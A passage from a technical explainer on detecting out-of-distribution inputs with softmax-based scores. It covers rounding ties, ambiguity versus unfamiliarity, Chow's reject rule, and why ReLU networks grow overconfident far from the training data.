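| The half they share | Other half 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | Other half 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on one class | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 on each of two classes | 2.45 | 2.50 |

The Gini coefficient ranks the prediction with 0.25 and 0.25 as more familiar in the first row and less familiar in the second, although only the half that both predictions share has changed. A Rényi entropy of finite order can't reverse its ranking this way, because the shared classes add the same amount to both sums. The Rényi entropy of infinite order doesn't match the Gini coefficient either, because it gives the same ranking as MSP, which ties the two predictions in the first row while the Gini coefficient does not.

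### Near-certain predictions

Classifiers often give one class a probability close to 1. Suppose two predictions over ten classes both give 0.99 to the same class. The first gives the remaining 0.01 to one other class, and the second spreads it evenly over the other nine. The first prediction majorizes the second, so the scores can't rank them in opposite orders, but the size of the gap between them varies greatly from score to score.

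| Score | One rival | Nine rivals | MSP at which one rival would match nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gini impurity | 0.0198 | 0.0199 | 0.98995 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.985 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.898 | 0.890 | 0.95 |

The last column shows how far each score's ranking can differ from MSP's. The Gini coefficient gives the prediction with nine rivals the same score as one with 0.95 on its top class and 0.05 on a single rival. For entropy, the single-rival prediction with the same score has a top probability of 0.985. For impurity, that probability is barely below 0.99, so impurity and MSP give almost the same ranking here.

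The difference between entropy and the Gini coefficient grows as the classifier becomes more certain. Let ε be the probability outside the top class. If one rival class holds all of ε, the entropy is about ε(1 + log(1/ε)), and spreading ε evenly over nine rivals adds ε log 9. This addition raises the entropy by 39% at ε = 0.01 but by only 15% at ε = 0.000001, because log(1/ε) has grown. The ranking by entropy therefore slowly approaches the ranking by MSP on very confident predictions. The ranking by the Gini coefficient does not, because R exceeds 1 by five times as much with nine rivals as with one, however small ε is.

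### When rounding produces ties

Because computers store probabilities with limited precision, MSP can give the same score to predictions that differ. In the common 32-bit format (single precision), numbers just below 1 are spaced about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the probabilities of all the other classes add up to less than about half that spacing, the top probability rounds to 1. In a two-class classifier, this happens when the gap between the logits reaches about 17. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that once the top probability has rounded to 1, raising the top logit further doesn't change that probability.

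Each tied ID–OOD pair counts as half in the AUROC. If 40% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs have a stored MSP of 1, then 8% of all pairs are tied and contribute 4 points to the AUROC. With exact values, the same pairs could have contributed anything from 0 to 8 points. No threshold can separate the tied inputs, so a detector that accepts any of them accepts them all, including the OOD ones.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes this problem. Storing logits in 16 bits to save disk space made MSP much worse at ranking predictions, and returning to 32 bits did not fully solve it. On a vision transformer, rounding at 32 bits lowered the AUROC for finding wrong predictions by 9% on CIFAR-10. The effect was marginal on the study's convolutional network, which was less accurate and less confident. According to the paper, the problem also affects published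 OOD comparisons that use MSP on vision transformers.

Lower precision makes ties much more common. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many systems use to run large networks faster, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes the same problem in search engines, where documents with different relevance can get equal scores. It notes that results can become unpredictable if the evaluation code ignores ties, because tied documents are then ordered arbitrarily.

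Entropy is less vulnerable to rounding if the code adds up its terms directly. In single precision, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is too small to change a number close to 1, but it can be stored on its own and contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the entropy. Some of entropy's advantage over MSP on very confident networks could therefore come from rounding. The effect on Gini impurity depends on which formula the code uses. The form 1 − Σp_i² loses the small probabilities when they are added to a number near 1, whereas Σp_i(1 − p_i) keeps them.

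For MSP, the solution is to rank inputs by −log s, where s is the sum of exp(z_j − z_max) over every class except the top one. Because MSP = 1/(1 + s), this gives the same order as exact MSP, but the computer never has to store a number close to 1. For two images with logit gaps of 18 and 25 in a two-class problem, MSP rounds to 1 for both, while −log s is 18 and 25.

The usual precautions against numerical errors don't remove these ties. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses two such precautions. One subtracts a constant, such as the largest logit, before exponentiating, which prevents exponentials from becoming too large to store. The other replaces the softmax's division with a subtraction of logarithms. Both still return the top probability as a number near 1, which rounds as before.

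*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, which in a two-class classifier prevents tied scores until the gap between the logits is about 37. Converting the probabilities afterwards would not undo the rounding. The paper also suggests dividing the logits by a temperature, but with more than two classes this can change the ranking. If a commercial classifier returns only probabilities, an engineer can replace 1 − MSP with the sum of the probabilities of all classes except the top one, provided the service hasn't already rounded them to zero.

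## Ambiguity, error and unfamiliarity

A low score can mean that an input fits several of the known classes, that the prediction is probably wrong, or that the input is unlike the training data. An OOD detector should flag only the last of these, but a score computed from class probabilities responds to all three. The three conditions often occur separately, as four inputs to a digit classifier show.

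| Input | Fits several classes? | Wrong prediction? | Unlike the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit halfway between 1 and 7 | Yes | About half the time | No, if training included such digits |
| A clear 4 that the classifier reads as 9 | No | Yes | No |
| A clear 7 in chalk on a brick wall | No | Possibly not | Yes |
| A photograph of a shirt | No | Yes | Yes |

Doubt about the halfway digit is aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the input itself, so more training data would not remove it. Doubt about the shirt is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with suitable training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses the same two examples, a digit between 1 and 7 and an image of clothing. Either kind can lead to an error.

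Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024) point out in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the classifier can measure. If a classifier sorts apples and pears by weight alone, many fruits fit both classes. Measuring shape as well separates most of them, which lowers the aleatoric uncertainty. But some combinations of weight and shape are missing from the training data, so the epistemic uncertainty rises.

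### A halfway digit and a shirt

Suppose a classifier with ten digit classes receives images of a clear 7, a digit halfway between 1 and 7, and a shirt. Its response to the digits is fairly predictable if it has trained on similar images. Training does not determine its response to the shirt, so the table gives two possibilities for that image.

| Input | Probabilities | MSP | Entropy | Gini coefficient | Gini impurity |
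|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.991 for 7, 0.001 for each other digit | 0.991 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Halfway digit | 0.48 for 1 and for 7, 0.005 for each other digit | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Shirt, uncertain prediction | 0.28 for 3, 0.08 for each other digit | 0.28 | 2.17 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Shirt, confident prediction | 0.991 for 8, 0.001 for each other digit | 0.991 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

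A digit classifier might receive a clear 7, a digit halfway between two classes, and a picture of a shirt. If it spreads its probability for the shirt over all ten digits, all three scores rank the shirt as the most suspect input, and a suitable threshold flags it while accepting the halfway digit. If the classifier is instead as confident that the shirt is an 8 as it is about the clear 7, those two inputs get the same scores. A threshold that flags the halfway digit but accepts the 7 then also accepts the shirt.

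Fakour and colleagues give similar examples for a classifier of cats and dogs. A photograph of both animals may get 50% for each class, which is the same output as complete uncertainty, even if the network has recognised both. A photograph of a cactus might get 15% and 85%. With only two classes, all four scores would rank the cactus as more familiar than the photograph of both animals.

### Where an OOD input has to land

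Published AUROCs for OOD detection with softmax probabilities range from about 75% to 99%, and methods designed specifically to measure uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues point out that the AUROC should be 50% if, as researchers have often written, softmax probabilities can't capture epistemic uncertainty at all. They looked in the last layer of the network for the reason softmax probabilities do better.

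That layer receives a list of features for each image, which we can treat as a point in space. Training gathers the points of each class into a cluster. A decision boundary, where two classes are equally likely, runs between the clusters. With two classes and a single feature, the clusters might lie around −4 and 4, with the boundary at 0. MSP is 50% at the boundary and rises with distance from it. If 95% of the training images lie more than 3 away from the boundary, a threshold that accepts those images flags only inputs between −3 and 3.

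Pearce and colleagues call this the valid OOD region, the set of points that score as more uncertain than a chosen share of the training data. They prove that with two classes and opposite weights, the region for both MSP and entropy is a strip along the decision boundary. A density score instead estimates how common training images are around a point and flags any input in a sparse area. The table compares the two approaches for three OOD inputs in the example.

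| Position of the OOD input | MSP or entropy | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, between the clusters | Flags it | Flags it |
| 9, far beyond a cluster | Accepts it | Flags it |
| 4, inside a cluster | Accepts it | Accepts it |

At 9, the classifier is more confident than on nearly all its training images, an effect that Pearce and colleagues call softmax extrapolation. At 4, the OOD input has the same features as a typical training image, and no score computed from the final features can detect this feature overlap. MSP and entropy therefore detect OOD inputs only when they land near the decision boundaries. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why they often do.

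### The arrangement of the classes

A network has one weight vector per class, and the logit for a class is largest when the feature vector points in the same direction as its weights. Pearce and colleagues show that the usual training loss, with a penalty on large weights, is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and point as far apart as possible. They assume that the classes are equally common, that the class clusters lie equally far from the origin and that there are enough features. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is then −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120° with three classes and about 96° with ten.

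The trained networks they examined came fairly close to this arrangement. Their weight vectors had similar lengths and nearly equal angles between them, and the biases were small. In networks with many classes, the vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in slightly more similar directions.

An uneven arrangement of weight vectors can make the MSP rise when it should fall. In one of their examples, with three classes and two features, the weight vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). An image with features (1, 0) points in the same direction as the first weight vector and has an MSP of 66.5%. Turning its features by 26°, away from the first and third weight vectors and toward the second, gives (0.9, −0.44). The image then fits the first class less well, but its MSP rises to 70.0% because the third class's logit falls by more than the first's. If the three weight vectors were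 120° apart, the same turn would lower the MSP from 69.1% to 64.2%.

To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained versions of a small network on three MNIST digits, freezing the last-layer weights in several patterns and leaving them free to train in one version. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, as the OOD data. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the version with evenly spread weights and the one with trainable weights had a high AUROC. This is good evidence that the arrangement affects detection, because the accuracy hardly changed. But it comes from three runs on three classes, with OOD images that look nothing like digits.

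### The filtering of unfamiliar features

Good arrangement helps only if OOD inputs produce features that don't strongly indicate one class. Pearce and colleagues argue that a deep network acts as a filter, because training keeps the features that separate the known classes and discards most other information. An OOD image seldom contains those features at their usual strength and in their usual combination. This account agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that unknown objects activate fewer familiar features, and adds that the combination of features also matters.

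They summarise the two factors in a simplified formula. If L is the length of the feature vector and cos θ measures how closely it points at the nearest class, then MSP ranks inputs roughly in the order of

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−L (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))).

With ten classes, the formula gives these values.

| | Usual combination (cos θ = 1) | Unusual combination (cos θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong features (L = 6) | 0.99 | 0.81 |
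| Weak features (L = 3) | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Either change lowers the score, and both together lower it most. The formula assumes a perfectly even arrangement and omits a scaling constant, so only the order of the values is meaningful.

Pearce and colleagues also trained a classifier on MNIST digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then scored more than 100 million random patterns to find the ones it classified with the highest confidence. These patterns were noisy but contained traces of the digits that the classifier assigned to them. This supports the idea of a filter, but it describes only the extreme top of the ranking and doesn't show that ordinary noise gets a low score. In another experiment, they trained networks of different depths on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other dataset as OOD data. Accuracy soon stopped improving with depth, while the AUROC kept rising significantly,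 as it should if more layers filter better.

### Feature overlap and extrapolation

Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much of the remaining error comes from each cause. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and tested it with the other four as OOD data. They compared entropy with a density score fitted to the final features. If the density score detects an OOD input that entropy misses, the input's features must lie away from the training clusters, so Pearce and colleagues attributed the difference in AUROC between the two scores to extrapolation or ambiguous training images. They attributed the density score's remaining error to feature overlap.

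| Trained on | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for the overlap on CIFAR-10, but its own AUROC and average both require 10.7.)

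On average, feature overlap reduced detection performance more than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, which Pearce and colleagues note is contrary to common intuition. Overlap mattered more than the other two on the three sets of colour photographs, but less on the greyscale digits and clothing.

The method can also overestimate overlap, because a density score that describes the training clusters poorly will miss inputs that don't overlap with them, and those misses count as overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned the density score extensively to reduce this problem, but they chose the settings with the best AUROC, which makes the score look better than it would on unknown OOD data. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the experiment doesn't show which is larger.

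In one of their examples of overlap, they included ankle boots among the classes of a clothing classifier, and the network consistently labelled MNIST digits as ankle boots with high confidence. The features that separated boots from the other clothes were apparently also present in the digits. Replacing MSP with entropy or the Gini coefficient would not help, because the digits and the boots produce similar features and therefore similar probabilities.

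Features learned from a larger dataset may keep such inputs separate from in-distribution ones. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on one of five datasets, of satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers or beans. With the other four datasets as OOD data, the average AUROC was 99.0% for MSP, 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for the density score. The five datasets are very different, so this result gives little evidence about near-OOD inputs.

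### When the training data are ambiguous

Pearce and colleagues used datasets in which most images have one clear label. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) instead used Dirty-MNIST, a dataset they made by mixing ordinary MNIST digits with generated digits that have several plausible labels, such as shapes between two numbers. They trained three kinds of network on it and used Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data.

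Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well, but the clothing images had entropies across the whole range, so many of them had entropies similar to those of clear or ambiguous digits. Pearce and colleagues list an AUROC of 84% for softmax scores in this test, compared with about 94% in their own experiments with ordinary MNIST. The networks also differed, so ambiguity may not account for the whole gap. An AUROC of 84% is still far above chance, so the ambiguous digits weaken the score but don't make it useless.

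Mukhoti and colleagues proposed measuring feature density as well as entropy. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), fits a Gaussian to the final features of each training class and adds these up to estimate the density at a new input. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the class probabilities should not be trusted. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. When they increased the training set from 1% to 2% and then 10% of Dirty-MNIST, the density of the test images rose while their entropy stayed about the same. This is the expected result, because more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, which density measures, but not the aleatoric uncertainty measured by entropy.

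The density only works if the network keeps different inputs apart. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore used networks with shortcuts between layers and limited how much each layer could stretch the distances between inputs. In two older types of network without these features, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped. DDU is not a training-free score because it changes how the network trains and needs statistics from the training images.

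Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) published a later version with results on ordinary benchmarks. The table shows AUROCs, including those of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks and uses the entropy of the average as the score.

| Trained on | OOD data | Entropy | DDU density | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
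| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-O | 51.4% | 71.3% | 60.3% |

The gain over entropy was only about two points on the near-OOD datasets for CIFAR. It was much larger on ImageNet-O, where entropy did barely better than chance.

Ambiguity did more damage when Mukhoti and colleagues used entropy to choose new training images. They started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five images with the highest uncertainty from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. With entropy, accuracy on clear digits never rose above about 50%. With the DDU density, it reached 70% after 240 images. Digits that fit several labels tend to have high entropy, but training on them improves the network little. A reviewer who receives the inputs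 with the highest entropy could likewise spend most of the day on ambiguous digits.

Entropy can miss an unfamiliar object. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested networks that label every pixel of a photograph. In one photograph, the network mislabelled a large patch. The density was low over the whole patch, but the entropy was high only along the edges of objects, where a pixel could belong to either side. Their supplementary material lists recent papers that used entropy or confidence as an OOD score, none of which examined whether ambiguity affected the results.

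### What a single network cannot show

Mukhoti and colleagues' second argument concerns differences between networks. If several networks have trained separately on the same data, the entropy of their average prediction has two parts:

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement.

The disagreement (formally, the mutual information between the label and the choice of network) is high when each network is sure of a different answer. Researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty. Fakour and colleagues describe ten networks that all give a digit a 30% probability of being a 2. The networks' agreement suggests that the 30% reflects ambiguity in the image, which one network's output could not show.

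The table applies the formula to two networks that distinguish only 1 from 7.

| Input | Probability of 7 from each network | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Halfway digit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Shirt | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The ensemble's average prediction is equally uncertain about the halfway digit and the shirt, but the networks disagree only about the shirt. Each network therefore gives the shirt a lower entropy than the halfway digit. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have similar entropy under the ensemble and the networks disagree sufficiently more about one of them, some of the networks must give that one the lower entropy. They conclude that a single network's entropy may rank unfamiliar inputs inconsistently.

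The proof doesn't apply to the clear 7 and the shirt, because the ensemble's entropy differs greatly between them. In the table, each network gives the shirt a higher entropy than the clear 7, so entropy would detect the shirt if all the digits were clear. Pearce and colleagues accept that networks vary more on OOD inputs, but expect their average entropy to rise there too. They regard the two papers as complementary and attribute most of the apparent contradiction to strong wording and different data.

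The preprint by Mukhoti and colleagues and the paper by Pearce and colleagues agree that entropy mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity, and the density score did better than entropy in both sets of experiments. They disagree about the preprint's claim that softmax entropy is inherently unsuitable for capturing epistemic uncertainty. An AUROC well above 50% is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of that claim. Pearce and colleagues propose treating the ability to capture epistemic uncertainty as a matter of degree.

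They also suggest checking the classifier's accuracy on training and test data. If both are high, few of the images can be ambiguous, so ambiguity should do little harm to the score. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the images may be ambiguous or the classifier may have learned its classes badly.

### Chow's rule

As noted for DOCTOR, MSP is the best score for finding errors when the class probabilities are exactly right. The rule behind this goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied when a recognition system should refuse to answer. Suppose a machine reads handwritten amounts on cheques. Correcting a misread cheque takes 20 minutes, and reading one by hand takes 1 minute. If the machine's class probabilities are exactly right, its best guess is wrong with probability 1 − MSP, so accepting the guess leads to an average of 20 × (1 − MSP) minutes of correction. This is more than 1 minute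 when MSP is below 0.95, so the machine should pass those cheques to a person.

If the loss from a refusal is a fraction c of the loss from an error, the rule is to refuse when MSP < 1 − c. This minimises the expected loss for each input, and therefore the total.

The rule is equally good when the number of refusals is fixed. Suppose a system refuses an input with an MSP of 0.7 and accepts one with an MSP of 0.6. Swapping them reduces the expected number of errors by 0.1. We can repeat such swaps until every refused input has a lower MSP than every accepted one, at which point no other choice of refusals gives fewer expected errors.

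The previous section compared prediction A, which gave one class 0.75 and spread the rest over nine others, with prediction B, which split its probability evenly between two classes. If these are the true probabilities and a person can check only one of the inputs, B is the better choice for avoiding errors, because checking it leaves a 25% chance of error and checking A leaves 50%. MSP and Gini impurity rank B as more uncertain. Entropy and the Gini coefficient rank A as more uncertain, because they also depend on how widely the remaining probability is spread, which doesn't affect the chance that the top class is wrong.

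### Why the proof does not cover OOD inputs

Chow's argument assumes that the predicted class is correct with a probability equal to the MSP. When a digit classifier is given an image of a shirt, the predicted class is always wrong, whatever the MSP. Better estimates would not fix this, because the shirt has no true digit probabilities to estimate. Mukhoti and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that the class probabilities are undefined for an input that the training distribution never produces.

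The argument can be repaired by adding a second probability. Let u be the probability that an input is OOD, and m the true probability of the predicted class if the input is ID. An OOD input never yields a correct prediction, so

probability of a correct prediction = (1 − u) × m.

This product is the best score for a system that should avoid every wrong answer. If the only aim is to reject OOD inputs, the best score is 1 − u. The table compares the three scores on the digits and the confidently classified shirt.

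| Input | u | m | 1 − u | (1 − u) × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Halfway digit | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Shirt read as an 8 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(For the shirt, m is the classifier's own estimate.) A score based on m alone ranks the halfway digit as most suspect and misses the shirt, while a perfect OOD score flags the shirt but treats the halfway digit as no riskier than the clear 7. Only the product ranks all three correctly for avoiding errors.

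Estimating u is difficult. By Bayes' rule, it depends on how common the input is among ID inputs, how common it is among OOD inputs and how often the system receives OOD inputs. Cross-entropy training evaluates only the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the labels given an image, so the classifier doesn't have to learn how common the image is. MSP can therefore serve as a proxy for 1 − u only through the indirect effects that Pearce and colleagues describe.

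### One score for both tasks

A score that is better at detecting OOD inputs can therefore be worse at detecting errors. According to *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), Xia and Bouganis found that many methods that beat MSP at OOD detection are worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions on ID inputs.

Xia and Bouganis proposed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), which supplements the softmax score to separate OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs. Ray and Srivastava report that it consistently matched or outperformed MSP across several OOD datasets and network types. The product (1 − u) × m shows why such a combination can work. For example, a detector could rank inputs by MSP and lower the score only when an image's features are much weaker than usual. Most ID images would keep their order, so the detector would find errors almost as well as with MSP alone,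 while some confidently classified OOD images would move down the ranking.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark around the combined task. They count any wrong prediction as a failure, whether the image is difficult, damaged or from an unknown class. A correct prediction on an unusual image, such as the chalk 7, is not a failure. By this standard, plain MSP was the best method overall, even though many of the other methods came from research that reported improvements over it.

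Chow's rule makes this result less surprising. When most failures are errors on known classes, u is low for nearly every input and the best score is close to m. When many inputs come from unknown classes, u matters more, so the ranking of the methods could change. To choose between the methods, an engineer needs to know roughly which failures are more common and whether a correct answer on an unfamiliar input is acceptable.

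### Whether the methods answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues' objection to scores based on class probabilities, described in the first section, is in effect that these scores estimate m rather than 1 − u. They raise a similar objection to scores based on features, which treat distance from the training images as a sign that an input is OOD. A cat–dog classifier learns features that separate cats from dogs, so an airplane's features can be close to those of the cats. An unusual cat's features can also be far from those of the other cats.

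The ankle boot example supports this argument because the network mapped digits among the boots, where neither a density score nor the class probabilities could reliably separate the two. DDU reduces this risk by making the network preserve more differences between inputs, but it still estimates unfamiliarity from features learned for classification.

Pearce and colleagues give a partial answer by explaining why class probabilities often carry information about unfamiliarity, even though networks aren't trained to provide it. But they describe a tendency in trained networks, not a guarantee. The AUROC of 99% with an EfficientNet doesn't settle whether the probabilities reliably indicate unfamiliarity either, because satellite images and flowers share few features. A harder test would use OOD inputs that share the features separating the known classes, as the digits did with the boots.

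## Confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and what can be corrected without retraining

The softmax is shift-invariant, meaning that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of (1, 0, 0) and (101, 100, 100) both give probabilities of 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%, so they have the same MSP, entropy, Gini coefficient and Gini impurity.

The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, can carry useful information. Liu and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the energy score, compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number from SVHN, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The MSP was 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number. The energy score, which keeps the level, was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number.

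The cross-entropy loss also depends only on the probabilities, so adding 5 to all the logits of one image and subtracting 20 from all those of another wouldn't change it. Training therefore doesn't directly determine the overall level of the logits, which matters for any score that uses that level.

A classifier can also be confident on an unfamiliar input because the gaps between its logits are large, and for many networks these gaps grow without limit.

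### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α, which moves x along a ray away from the origin.

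The first step is to divide the input space into regions within which each ReLU is either always on or always off. Within a region, every logit is therefore a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. There are finitely many regions, because a network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N on/off patterns.

The second step shows that the ray eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray can't leave a region and come back to it. After finitely many crossings, the ray therefore enters a region that it never leaves.

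In that last region, the logit of class k is

z_k = α s_k + a_k,

where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others, and its lead over each of them grows in proportion to α. Since MSP = 1/(1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes), it tends to 1.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. It requires that no two classes have identical weights on the input within a region, because the gap between their scores would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope. The theorem does not cover transformers because their attention layers are not linear within regions.

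Logits of (2a, a, 0) show how quickly the probabilities change as a grows.

| a | MSP | Entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.67 |

All three scores approach the values for complete certainty, so replacing MSP with entropy or the Gini coefficient doesn't help.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that when only one input value grows, MSP, entropy and several other measures settle at a fixed level, provided that every logit in the final region depends on every input value. The same holds for the average of several networks. They had medical records in mind, where a single entry can be far outside its usual range. For example, a patient's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is a thousand times too large, but the classifier's uncertainty may be the same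 as for a weight ten times too large.

Unlike a ReLU network, a radial basis function network has low confidence on inputs far from all its training examples. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from those examples, so far from all of them every logit is close to zero. Hein and colleagues prove that each of the K classes then gets a probability close to 1/K. But changing the score can't give an existing ReLU network this behaviour.

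### The objection about pixels

Image pixels have a limited range, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, so an image can't be multiplied by an arbitrarily large number. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, and tested how much this matters. They generated random noise images and multiplied each by the smallest number that gave the classifier an MSP of 99.9%. They then moved the pixels back into the valid range and counted how many images still had an MSP above 95%.

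| Classifier trained on | Median multiplier | Still above 95% after correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Valid images can therefore produce the same high confidence, but they are unusual images. If we multiply uniform noise by 8.1 and set every value above 1 to 1, about 88% of the values are at the maximum, so the image is mostly white with darker specks. At a multiplier of 28.1, the share is 96%.

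Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images varied. The MNIST classifier gave smoothed noise a mean MSP of 0.46 without any multiplication, and the AUROC was 99.8%. The CIFAR-10 classifier gave such noise a mean MSP of 0.83, and the AUROC was 82.7%. Kang and colleagues' experiments with shifted data are also evidence against a general rule that confidence rises with distance, because the signal in the later layers of their networks usually became weaker. The theorem proves that some inputs get very high confidence, but it does not prove that OOD images usually do.

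Hein and colleagues also retrained the networks to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise images. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut the mean MSP on noise to 0.10 and raised the AUROC on SVHN from 85.0% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-100, whose images look more like CIFAR-10's, the AUROC fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.0%. Even a stronger version of this training only delayed the growth of the MSP along the ray, raising the median multiplier needed to reach 99.9% from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10.

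### Correct probabilities can still mislead

It might seem that more accurate probabilities would solve the problem. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example in which the probabilities are exactly right and MSP still fails. Each input is a single number x. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow normal distributions with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. Bayes' rule gives

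MSP(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4|x|)).

The density in the table measures how common ID inputs are near x, so an ideal detector would flag the inputs with the lowest density.

| x | Density of ID inputs | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.9999999 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

ID inputs are twice as common around 0 as around 4, yet MSP is lowest at 0 and higher at 4 than for a typical member of the class. At 6, where ID inputs hardly ever occur, it is higher still. Pearce and colleagues described this softmax extrapolation, and bad training can't be the cause here. The probability correctly reflects that an input at 6 is much more likely under one class than under the other, but it doesn't reflect that the input is very unlikely under both.

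### Overconfidence and the ranking

A score can still be useful when OOD inputs get high confidence, provided that ID inputs usually get more, as the MNIST classifier's results on noise showed. The table gives an example with a two-class classifier, three ID images and three OOD images. The gap between the two logits is five times as large for every image in the second row, but only for the OOD images in the third.

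| Logit gaps | MSP of the ID images | MSP of the OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.52 | 100% |
| Five times as large for all | 0.99998, 0.999, 0.986 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.60 | 100% |
| Five times as large for OOD only | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.60 | 67% |

The OOD scores in the last two rows are the same. In the second row, a threshold of 0.95 still separates the groups because the ID scores have risen too. In the third row, the groups overlap. If the OOD images had exactly the same scores as the ID images, the AUROC would be 50%.

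Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean MSP of 0.80 on house numbers, compared with 0.57 for their CIFAR-100 classifier. The CIFAR-10 classifier still distinguished house numbers from its own test images better, with an AUROC of 85% against 71%, because it was also more confident on those test images.

Calibration measures whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match its accuracy. If a calibrated classifier gives many images an MSP of 0.8, it classifies about 80% of them correctly. Engineers usually check this on ID data, so the result doesn't constrain the probabilities the classifier gives OOD inputs. Two classifiers could give identical probabilities on every ID image, and so be equally well calibrated on ID data, while one gave an OOD photograph of a shirt an MSP of 0.3 and the other gave it 0.99.

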